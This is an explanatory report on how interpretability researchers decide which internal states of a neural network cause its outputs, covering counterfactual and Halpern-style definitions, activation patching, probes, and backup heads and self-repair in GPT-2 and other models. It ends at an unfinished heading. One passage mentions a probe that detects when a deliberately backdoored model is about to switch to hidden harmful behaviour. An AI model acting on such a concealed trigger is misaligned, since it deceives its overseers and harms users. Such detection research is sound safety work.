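# Which internal states of a learned AI system cause its outputs

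## What it means for an internal state to cause an output

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers, called weights, that an automatic training procedure has set. Given an input, the program computes millions or billions of intermediate numbers to reach an output. A researcher can stop the program at any step, read or overwrite any of these intermediate numbers, and let the program continue. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do this to explain how networks produce their behaviour. Much of the interest in the field comes from people who work on AI safety and want more evidence about a system than its behaviour in tests.

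Access to a network's internal states has not settled which of them cause a given answer. This is partly because the states are numerous and interact, and partly because "cause" has several meanings, which usually identify the same causes in daily life but often identify different ones inside a network. Philosophers and computer scientists have spent about fifty years working out these meanings through examples involving assassins, barometers and forest fires. Interpretability research has mostly adopted the counterfactual meaning. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that the field has taken the benefits of this meaning while ignoring its known pitfalls.

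### How a language model computes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "The Colosseum is in", a competent model gives "Rome" a high logit.

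Most current language models are transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the standard version. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand entries long. That vector starts off a running sum, one for each position in the text, which researchers call the residual stream. The model then passes through its layers, and in each layer two kinds of component add something to the sum. If $h_\ell$ stands for the running sums after layer $\ell$, then

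$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The first addition, Attn, comes from a group of parallel attention heads. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, uses them to average the vectors there, transforms the average and adds the result to the running sum. Attention heads are the only parts of a standard transformer that move information from one position to another. For example, a head may carry information about "Colosseum" to the position of "in", where the model scores the next token.

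The second addition comes from a block called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which consists of neurons and processes each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the running sum, applies a simple nonlinear function (the original transformer used one that turns negative numbers into zero), and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the function's output, to the running sum. Barez and colleagues say that, roughly, heads route and combine information, while MLPs transform it and retrieve facts. After the last layer, the model computes the logits by multiplying the running sum at the final position by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary.

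If one writes out all the additions, the final running sum equals the original token vector plus everything that every head and every MLP has contributed. This makes the components look more separable than they are. The contributions do add up, but each component computed its own from the sum as it stood at that point, so a change to one early head alters what hundreds of later components contribute. (Real transformers also rescale the sum before each component takes it in, which disturbs the simple addition a little.)

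From here on, an activation is any number or list of numbers that the network computes while processing one input. A component is any part that a researcher can alter separately, such as a neuron, an attention head, or a whole layer.

### The network as a causal model

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes the structural-equation model, the standard formal tool for talking about causes. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and an assignment of values to all of these is called a context. Every other variable has an equation that gives its value as a function of other variables. If these dependencies contain no loops, the context determines the values of all the other variables.

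A transformer fits this description closely. The input tokens are the context, the activations are the remaining variables, and the equations are the network's code with its weights filled in. Within one run, later layers don't feed back into earlier ones, so there are no loops. If the program picks its next token at random, the random number is also part of the context. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the field's name to the idea that a causal mechanism is a function that maps some of a model's variables to others.

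In a neural network, the whole causal graph is known, and anyone can rerun the computation with a single value changed. This is unusual in science. An epidemiologist, for example, has to infer from data which variables influence which, and may get it wrong.

The equations describe ideal arithmetic, but the chip that carries it out has physical states. If those states are enough to produce the output, what is left for a computed state to cause? Philosophers call this problem the exclusion argument. A second problem is that the variables people want to talk about, such as which country a landmark is in, don't appear anywhere in the code. The theory of causal abstraction addresses when a simpler model that uses such variables is true of the network.

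### A cause in general and a cause on this run

"Smoking causes lung cancer" and "David's smoking caused his cancer" are different kinds of claim. Halpern calls the first "type causality" and the second "actual causality", and notes that scientists mostly care about the first. Both kinds appear in interpretability research, often in the same paper. A researcher can ask whether an attention head matters for completing sentences about landmarks, and answer by averaging over a few hundred prompts. Or they can ask whether that head's activation caused the model to produce "Rome" on a particular run.

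A head's effect on one run can't be inferred from its average effect across prompts, or the reverse. Suppose a head adds 2 to the right answer's logit on half of the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half. Its average effect is zero, although it changed the logit on every run. Conversely, a head that matters greatly for landmarks in general may have had no effect on this run, for example because the city's name appeared earlier in the prompt and other heads copied it from there.

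Research on circuits has divided along this line. A circuit is a subset of components that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish work that looks for a small set of components able to reproduce a behaviour across a whole dataset from work that traces how the network reached its answer to a single query. Only the second kind of work looks for actual causes, and definitions of "cause" begin to diverge there.

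### Counterfactual dependence

The modern literature begins with the definition most people would give first, counterfactual dependence. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) held that an event *e* causally depends on an event *c* if *e* would occur were *c* to occur, and would not occur were *c* not to occur. When both events did happen, the first condition is trivially true, so *e* depends on *c* if *e* would not have happened without *c*.

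The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two of Lewis's restrictions that carry over to networks. First, the two events must be distinct, so that neither is part of the other. A layer's activation therefore does not causally depend on the activation of a neuron in that layer, since the neuron's activation is one entry in the layer's. Second, the counterfactual must not "backtrack". To ask what would have happened without *c*, one holds the past fixed up to about the time of *c*, rather than inferring that something earlier must also have been different. Overwriting an activation in layer 10 while leaving layers 1 to 9 unchanged satisfies this second restriction.

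The phrase "had it not happened" is clear in Lewis's stories, where an assassin either fires or does not. But an activation in a network always has some value, so the phrase means nothing until someone chooses an alternative value. The alternative could be zero, the activation's average over many inputs, or its value on another prompt, and different choices can lead to different conclusions about whether the activation caused the output.

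Lewis defined causation as a chain of events, each counterfactually dependent on the one before, rather than as direct dependence of the effect on the cause. His reason was preemption, in which one event produces the effect while a backup would have produced it otherwise. For example, two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds back because the first fires. The dictator would still have died if the first had not aimed, but the first clearly killed him. Language models also have such backups. In overdetermination, by contrast, both assassins fire and either bullet would have been fatal. Lewis thought people have no clear judgement about such cases, and declined to test his theory on them. Interpretability researchers have more reason to consider them. Mueller's first complaint is that testing causes one at a time will systematically miss those that overdetermine an effect.

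### Interventions, proper and improper

Observing a variable's value is different from setting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a barometer. Air pressure influences both the barometer's reading and the weather, so low readings are associated with storms, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized the distinction. In his notation, $do(X=x)$ means replacing the equation for $X$ with $X = x$, leaving every other equation unchanged, and recomputing. For the barometer, $P(\text{storm} \mid \text{reading low})$ is higher than $P(\text{storm})$, but $P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{reading low}))$ equals $P(\text{storm})$.

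In this report, an intervention always means setting an internal state from outside, regardless of what would normally have produced it, and recomputing everything downstream. This operation is an idealisation in most sciences, but in a neural network it takes a few lines of code.

The philosopher James Woodward asked what an intervention must be like before its result says anything about whether $X$ causes $Y$. There are four conditions:

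- M1: the intervention is the only cause of $X$, and so cuts $X$ off from whatever usually sets it.
- M2: the intervention does not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
- M3: nothing that causes the intervention affects $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
- M4: the intervention leaves the other causes of $Y$ at their values, except for those on the path that leads from the intervention through $X$ to $Y$.

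M2 is the most important condition. The encyclopedia's example is a drug trial in which patients recover because they believe in the treatment, while the drug does nothing. The experimenter's action made them take the drug and also led to their recovery, but the drug didn't cause the recovery.

Changing the prompt is the most common intervention on a language model that can affect the output without going through the internal state being studied. If a researcher wants to know whether an activation in layer 5 causes the answer "Rome", and replaces "Colosseum" with "Louvre" in the prompt, both the activation and the answer change. But the new word also affects the output through every other head and neuron. Overwriting the layer-5 activation during a run, with the prompt unchanged, prevents this, so any change in the answer comes from the change to that activation.

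It does not close all of them for the claim that researchers usually have in mind, which is about a representation rather than a list of several thousand numbers. A representation is a state that carries information about something, here the city, and that the network uses because it carries that information. If the substituted list also differs from the original in other respects, such as the length of the landmark's name, those differences may change the output. The edit then satisfies M2 for the list of numbers but violates it for the representation. Reading the code will not reveal the violation, because the code contains only the numbers.

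Under M4, a proper intervention on $X$ lets components downstream of $X$ change in response, because they lie on a path from $X$ to $Y$. These changes can make up for the loss of $X$'s contribution, so an experiment can satisfy all four conditions and still find almost no effect from a state that produced the answer.

### Ablation, patching and two measures of effect

Researchers intervene on networks mainly in two ways. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, with an average over many inputs, or with a value from another input. Patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. The terms overlap, and researchers use them loosely.

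Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe activation patching in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation overwritten by the saved one. The experimenter measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats this for each activation of interest. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this to setting activations to zero because the experimenter can choose what varies. An activation may carry the language of the sentence, the identity of the landmark and the fact that the sentence is about a location, and setting it to zero removes all three. A patch from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and leaves the rest nearly the same, while a patch from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would test for language instead. A patching result therefore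 always concerns the difference between two prompts, and a component that treats both alike will show no effect, however important it is.

Researchers usually measure effects on the output by the logit difference, which is the score (logit) of the correct next token minus that of a chosen wrong one. Components add to a running sum, and the logit difference is almost linear in that sum, so it is a fair unit for dividing credit among them. Probabilities are less suitable because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. However, the logit difference also rises when a patch merely damages the model and lowers the logit of a confident wrong answer, so it helps to look at the two logits separately.

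Patching can go in either direction, and each direction has its formula. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, write $a$ for the factual prompt, $a'$ for the alternative, $M$ for the component or set of components under test, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ for the output on $a$ when $M$ has the value it takes on $a'$. Then

$$\text{necessity effect} = Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')),$$

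$$\text{sufficiency effect} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a', M(a')).$$

The necessity effect of $M$ is how much the output metric falls when $M$ alone takes its alternative value in an otherwise factual run. The sufficiency effect is how much the metric recovers when $M$ alone takes its factual value in an otherwise alternative run. These are also called the natural and the pure indirect effect, and Heimersheim and Nanda call the procedures noising and denoising. In an invented example, the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" is 4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt. If overwriting a head with its Louvre activation in the Colosseum run lowers the difference from 4 to 1, the head's necessity effect is 3. If restoring its Colosseum activation in the Louvre run raises the difference only from −4 to −3, its sufficiency effect is 1.

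Necessity and sufficiency are matters of degree here, and both are relative to the pair of prompts. Neither implies the other.

### A unit with two inputs

A circuit with three variables shows how these tests differ. Inputs $A$ and $B$, each on (1) or off (0), feed a unit $C$. In one version of the circuit, $C$ fires if either input is on, and in the other it fires only if both are. A threshold neuron can implement either version, depending on its threshold.

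| $A$ | $B$ | $C$ if either input is enough | $C$ if it needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose both inputs are on in the actual run, so $C$ fires in both versions. With the either-input unit, switching off just one of $A$ and $B$ doesn't stop $C$ from firing, because the other is still on. Neither input therefore passes the simple counterfactual test. Someone who checked the inputs one at a time would conclude that nothing caused $C$ to fire, which must be wrong, because switching off both stops it.

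Halpern's definition of an actual cause is an attempt to do better. Let $\varphi$ be the outcome, and let $X = x$ be the proposed cause, where $X$ may be one variable or several. Then $X = x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ under three conditions:

- AC1: $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both hold on the actual run.
- AC2: there is some set $W$ of other variables (possibly empty) and some alternative setting $x'$ such that, if one sets $X$ to $x'$ and holds $W$ at its actual values, $\varphi$ no longer holds.
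- AC3: $X$ is minimal, so that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC2 is the counterfactual test, except that the tester may also hold other variables fixed, but only at their actual values. This handles preemption. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so the tester may hold "Billy's rock hits" fixed at false. The bottle would then survive if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw counts as a cause.

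In the either-input unit, $A = 1$ alone does not satisfy AC2, even with freezing. The only other variable to freeze is $B$, whose actual value is 1, and with $B$ at 1 the unit fires whatever the value of $A$. Now let $X$ be the pair of inputs. Setting both to 0 stops $C$, so the pair satisfies AC2. It also satisfies AC3, because neither input satisfies AC2 alone. The cause is $A = 1$ and $B = 1$ together, and Halpern calls each input part of a cause.

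The two earlier definitions, which Halpern devised with Pearl in 2001 and 2005, give a different answer because they let the tester set other variables to values they did not have, subject to further checks. If the tester sets $B$ to 0, $C$ follows $A$ exactly, so $A = 1$ is a cause by itself. By the same argument, $B = 1$ is also a cause by itself.

The three definitions agree about the unit that needs both inputs. Switching off either input stops $C$, so each passes the simple test, and Halpern proves that anything that passes this test for an outcome is a cause of it under all three. The pair does not count as a further cause, because it is not minimal.

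| With both inputs on | Either input is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity effect of $A$ | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Sufficiency effect of $A$ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Simple counterfactual test | neither input | each input |
| Halpern's modified definition | the pair; each input is part of the cause | each input |
| Earlier definitions | each input | each input |

The first two rows, which take a run with both inputs off as the alternative, show why Heimersheim and Nanda insist that the two directions of patching are not mirror images. Removing inputs one at a time finds both members of a both-inputs unit and neither member of an either-input unit; restoring them one at a time does the reverse. Automated searches have a form of the same problem. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) considers a search that restores components in turn and drops any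 whose restoration changes nothing. In a both-inputs unit, the search restores $A$, finds no change and drops it. It then restores $B$ while $A$ is still restored, so the output jumps and the search credits only $B$. If it had started with $B$, it would have credited only $A$.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the both-inputs case with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. In a run on random words, restoring the head doesn't recover "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron recovers it completely, because the neuron's restored value already reflects both words and the head's copying. A large sufficiency effect for a late component therefore shows very little about where the network computed the answer.

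Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of a cause is the right one, and that the most one can do is show that a definition is useful. He sees merit both in calling each input a cause outright and in using a definition that distinguishes between the two units, as the modified one does. The modified definition is slightly better for experimental work because it points to the experiment that would reveal the cause, which is to switch off both inputs at once.

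That experiment takes a lot of computation when nobody knows which inputs belong together. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, built a program that finds every minimal actual cause of a small network's prediction under Halpern's modified definition. It looks for causes among the features of the input and treats the network as a single step. With up to 28 features, there were as many as $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ combinations of candidate cause and frozen variables, but the program pruned the search enough to finish each case within three minutes. More than two thirds of the predictions had more than one minimal cause. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, has 144 attention heads, and so more than $10^{43}$ sets of heads to consider.

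Whether a state counts as a cause also depends on how one describes the system. Halpern adds three intermediate variables to the either-input case: "$A$ only", "$B$ only" and "both". On the actual run the first two are off and the third is on. The tester may now freeze the first two at off. Switching $A$ off then turns off "both" as well, so $C$ doesn't fire and $A$ alone has become a cause, even though inputs and outputs are related exactly as before. Halpern regards this as a virtue, because anyone who puts the mechanism into the model presumably cares about it. In a network the intermediate variables are real, but the researcher still chooses whether to describe it in terms of neurons, heads or layers, and that choice can turn part of a cause into a cause on its own. A claim that some state caused an answer is therefore incomplete without the list of variables it is relative to. Freezing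 "$B$ only" at off also creates a state that the unaltered network would never produce, since "$B$ only" should be on when $A$ is off and $B$ is on.

### Why readable information may be unused

Long before patching became common, researchers looked for information in networks by training a second, usually simple, classifier, called a probe, on the activations. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a word is a noun or a verb, then the layer contains that information in some form. Probes take little compute and are often very accurate, but their accuracy does not show that the network uses the information they find.

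A successful probe doesn't show that the activation causes the output. The input influences both, as air pressure influences both a barometer and the weather, so the two will be correlated whether or not the activation causes the output. Barez and colleagues list more specific ways a probe can mislead. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused downstream. The probe may have detected something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. Or a powerful probe may be computing the property itself. One safeguard is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and check how much better it does on the real ones. The need for such baselines was not obvious at first. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many probing methods seemed to extract more from random embeddings than from trained ones.

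Studies that compare probing with intervention have found both decodable information that doesn't affect the output and states that affect the output but are hard to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers, which process pieces of an image as tokens, as they counted objects. In the final layer, probes could accurately recover the count from the tokens that covered the objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, but patching the object tokens flipped the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into features and compared those a probe relied on with those the model relied on. Ablating the features common to both flipped the model's output substantially more often than ablating equally large sets of probe-only or random features. Many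 of the features the probe relied on therefore carried information about the output but did little to cause it.

For some purposes a barometer is enough. Barez and colleagues cite a probe by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) that detected when a deliberately backdoored model was about to switch to its hidden harmful behaviour, with a score above 99% on a scale where guessing gets 50%. An alarm needs only to go off at the right time. A claim about what produced the behaviour needs an intervention, and one method turns the probe itself into one. If $w$ is the direction in which a linear probe finds the property, the experimenter removes that direction from the activation $h$,

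$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and lets the network carry on from $\tilde{h}$. If its performance drops, that is evidence that the network was using the information, provided the removal did not damage anything else along the way. If nothing changes, the network may never have used it. But it may also hold a second copy elsewhere, in which case the experimenter has switched off one input of an either-input unit, and this test cannot tell the two situations apart.

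## Choosing a name in GPT-2: main heads and their backups

GPT-2 small has second copies of this kind. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model ranks "Mary" above "John" as the next word. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated which of its 144 attention heads are responsible. The circuit they found is still the only one with a documented list of backup heads, so later researchers keep returning to it.

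### The circuit

The task is called indirect object identification, because "Mary" is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit exceeded the repeated name's by 3.56 on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. A simple way to produce this behaviour is to collect the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left over. The circuit they proposed does roughly this with 26 heads.

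They found it by working backwards from the logits with path patching. This method overwrites a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the logits, and leaves the other heads unchanged. The replacement values came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice.

The computation starts at the second "John". Two heads there put most of their attention weight on the first "John". Two more detect the repetition indirectly, using earlier heads that copy information about each word to the word after it. All four add a signal to the running sum indicating that this name has occurred before, and where.

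Four heads at the final word, "to", then put much of their weight on the second "John" and copy the signal to the final position. There it changes the queries of the heads in the last stage, the vectors that determine which earlier positions those heads weight, and so lowers the weight they give to "John". The signal has two parts, the name itself and its position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues altered one part at a time and found that the position mattered more.

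The last stage consists of three name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. They put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" on average, and copy that name to the output. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it put all its attention on a given name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name-movers, lower the score of the name they attend to.

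If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added in the middle, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from under 1%. An extra mention of "John" in the same place caused no such increase.

### What happens when the name-movers are gone

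Wang and colleagues then removed all three name-movers at once by replacing each head's output with its average over the sentences with three unrelated names. They did this mainly to check that they hadn't missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching with these heads removed, they found other heads that now wrote the right name to the output. They picked the eight strongest and called them backup name-movers.

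Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same thing more fully in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They used one sentence template, on which the intact model's logit difference is 2.57, and removed heads by setting their outputs to zero.

| Heads removed | Effects of removing each head alone, added up | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
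| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the name-movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28, and removing the backups lowers it by about the same amount. Removing both groups lowers it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the drop predicted from the eleven heads' separate effects. This is how an either-input unit would look in a real network, though a leaky one, since removing either group alone still has some effect. About half of the original logit difference remains after removing all eleven heads, so the main heads and backups only partly explain why the model prefers "Mary".

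Gong and colleagues also added up the direct effects of the heads in each group on the score for "Mary" relative to "John", before and after removing the name-movers.

| | Intact model | Name-movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

(The contributions don't add up exactly to the logit difference because the table includes only heads.) The name-movers' 2.52 disappears, and the backups make up about 1.1 of it. But the other 133 heads make up about 1.2, so the usual statement that eight backups compensate for the name-movers explains only about half of the recovery. Gong and colleagues do not break down the larger group. It includes the two negative name-movers, which plausibly suppress "Mary" less once the name-movers stop promoting it. If so, much of the recovery comes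 from this weaker suppression rather than from other heads taking over the name-movers' role.

### Self-repair in other models

Something similar happens in larger models and on other tasks. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They compared two measures of how much a layer matters, both based on replacing the layer's output and recording the change in the top token's logit. The total effect is the change when everything downstream recomputes, and the direct effect is the change when every other component is held at its original value.

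For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing an important layer should also damage whatever relies on it. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts, attention layer 20 contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They also found that late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit, lowered it less after they removed the attention layer that promoted it. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

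Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 has backup heads because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still compensates when components are disabled. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would also favor networks that don't depend on any one component, but they did not test this.

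Replacing a whole attention layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed single heads on ordinary text, in models from several families. For the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B they used a million tokens of its training data. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

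where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head was adding 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

By this measure, many heads in later layers are partly repaired. The amount of repair for the same head varies widely from one token to the next, so a rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" would be wrong. Repair sometimes exceeds what the head had contributed, in which case the model does better without the head.

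Some of the repair happened to heads in the last layer, where no other component is left to compensate. The explanation is normalisation. Before it computes the logits, a transformer divides the running sum by a scale $S$ that is proportional to the sum's length. A head that agrees with the rest of the model makes the sum longer. Removing the head shortens the sum, the new scale $S'$ is smaller, and division by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains:

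$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers for illustration, that the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the scale shrinks by 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have come back, although no component did anything new. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

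Normalisation can't explain the backups in GPT-2, though. Rescaling multiplies the gap between "Mary" and "John" by a constant, so it can't change which name is ahead, and a 2% rescaling changes a gap of 2.57 by only 0.05. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation scales at their values in the intact model, the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

### Suzy, Billy and the value that stays fixed

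Mueller classes both the backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, which Halpern illustrates with a story in which Suzy and Billy can each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits the bottle if she throws. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

| | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle shatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | yes | no | yes |
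| Suzy doesn't throw | no | yes | yes |
| Suzy doesn't throw; "Billy's rock hits" stays at "no" | no | no | no |
| Billy doesn't throw | yes | no | yes |

Suzy's throw fails the simple counterfactual test in the second row but passes Halpern's test in the third. Billy's throw fails Halpern's test because Suzy's rock did hit the bottle. The bottle therefore breaks whether or not Billy throws, no matter which variable is held at its actual value.

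When a backup is complete, removing the main cause changes nothing, as in the second row of the table. This seems to contradict Mueller, who writes that under preemption simple ablation would discover the main cause and miss only the backup. In GPT-2, the name-movers have an effect of 0.28 only because the backups compensate incompletely, and a researcher with a strict threshold could easily have missed them. Wang and colleagues found them because path patching leaves the other heads unchanged, as in the third row.

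Gong and colleagues ran the third row's test on the backups alone, removing the name-movers and holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the effect of the name-movers rose from 0.28 to 0.85. If everything else is held fixed as well, the effect is 2.52, the name-movers' whole direct contribution. That would leave a logit difference of about 0.05 and make the choice between the names nearly even. The effect of the same three heads on the same sentences is thus 0.28, 0.85 or 2.52, depending on what else the experimenter allows to change. All three figures are correct, so a claim about how much these heads matter needs to include that condition.

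### Averaging over what to hold fixed

Holding the backups fixed is easy once somebody has found them. In a new circuit nobody knows which components to hold, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues deal with this by trying many choices and averaging. They call the components that stay fixed witnesses. With $W$ for the witnesses, and the other symbols as in the earlier formula, the necessity effect becomes

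$$\text{NIE}_{M;W}(a,a') = Y(a, M(a), W(a)) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a)).$$

The change is in the second term, where the witnesses, which must lie downstream of $M$, keep their factual values while $M$ takes its alternative ones. The witness-integrated effect is the average of this quantity over randomly drawn sets of components and witnesses:

$$\text{WINIE}(a,a') = \mathbb{E}_{(M,W)}\left[\text{NIE}_{M;W}(a,a')\right].$$

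In the rock example, the effect of Suzy's throw ($M$) rises from 0 to 1 when "Billy's rock hits" is the witness. For GPT-2, the alternative prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, so that "Mary" and "John" are equally plausible as the next word.

| | Scored alone | With witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Name-movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backups | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Scored alone, the backups look about five times as important as the heads they back up. With witnesses, the order reverses.

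That success was on a circuit whose right answer was known in advance. It is less clear whether holding witnesses fixed helps find circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues built a search that learns which sets of heads have large effects, and tried it with and without witnesses. Holding all eligible witnesses fixed made the resulting circuits worse on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to the task, but removing them did less damage. This may be partly because the search already draws large sets, and a set containing both a main head and its backup reveals their joint effect even when nothing is held fixed. On a measure of how much damage removing a circuit does, the search scored 0.65 across fifteen combinations of model and task, using one default setting per model. Patching heads one at a time and ranking them by their signed effects scored 0.64.

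### Removing the main heads to find the backups

Gong and colleagues ask the opposite question. Given the main heads, which others become important once those are gone? Their method, conditional co-ablation, removes each candidate head twice, once from the intact model and once from the model without the main heads, and compares the damage. Let $S$ now be the set of main heads and $z_A$ the model's logits after the removal of set $A$. The score of a candidate $u$ is

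$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}\left(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\right) - \mathcal{E}\left(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\right),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities the intact model gives to each token and averaged over prompts. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. A backup scores high because its removal does little at first and much more later.

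The method ranked the 141 heads other than the name-movers, and Gong and colleagues checked where the eight documented backups fell in that ranking. They report the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would give 0.5.

| Ranking by | Probability |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best attribution score from the intact model | 0.665 |
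| Effect of removing the head after the name-movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The improvement from 0.758 to 0.941 comes from subtracting the importance a head already had. The ranking also depends on which heads count as the main ones. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the model. Starting from those sets, the method was no better than chance at finding the backups, scoring about 0.40.

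An attribution score estimates a head's effect on the output, and 0.665 is the best result for scores of that type. Other measurements on the intact model do far better. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name-movers gives 0.93, and ranking them by how much attention they pay to "Mary" gives 0.96. Someone who knows how name-movers behave can therefore readily detect the backups in the intact model. The advantage of conditional co-ablation is that it doesn't require this knowledge.

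The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because the eight labels came from an experiment that removed the name-movers. To address this, Gong and colleagues made a second list of five dormant heads, which they chose only by their attention, copying and small direct contributions in the intact model. The method scored 0.983 on that list.

Although the method ranks all 141 heads well overall, only four of its top eight are documented backups. Gong and colleagues removed those eight along with the name-movers, and compared the result with removing the name-movers and the documented backups. On a typical prompt, the two logit differences were 0.99 apart. With eight random heads in place of the top eight, the gap was 1.24, which is not much worse. On other mechanisms and prompt forms, the score agreed in direction with an independent measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation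 was only 0.12.

The two methods' numbers are not directly comparable because they come from different interventions. Gong and colleagues set outputs to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues substitute outputs from a sentence with a third name. Zeroing a head also removes the part of its output that is the same on every sentence, which later components may rely on. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing outputs with averages. Removing the backups from the intact model causes a drop of 0.30 in one study and 0.74 in the other, but this difference does not show that either study is wrong. All three studies agree that removing the name-movers alone has a small effect, about 0.18 for Wang and colleagues (5% of 3.56), 0.28 for Gong and colleagues and 0.14 for Vaidyanathan and colleagues.

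### Are the backups really held back?

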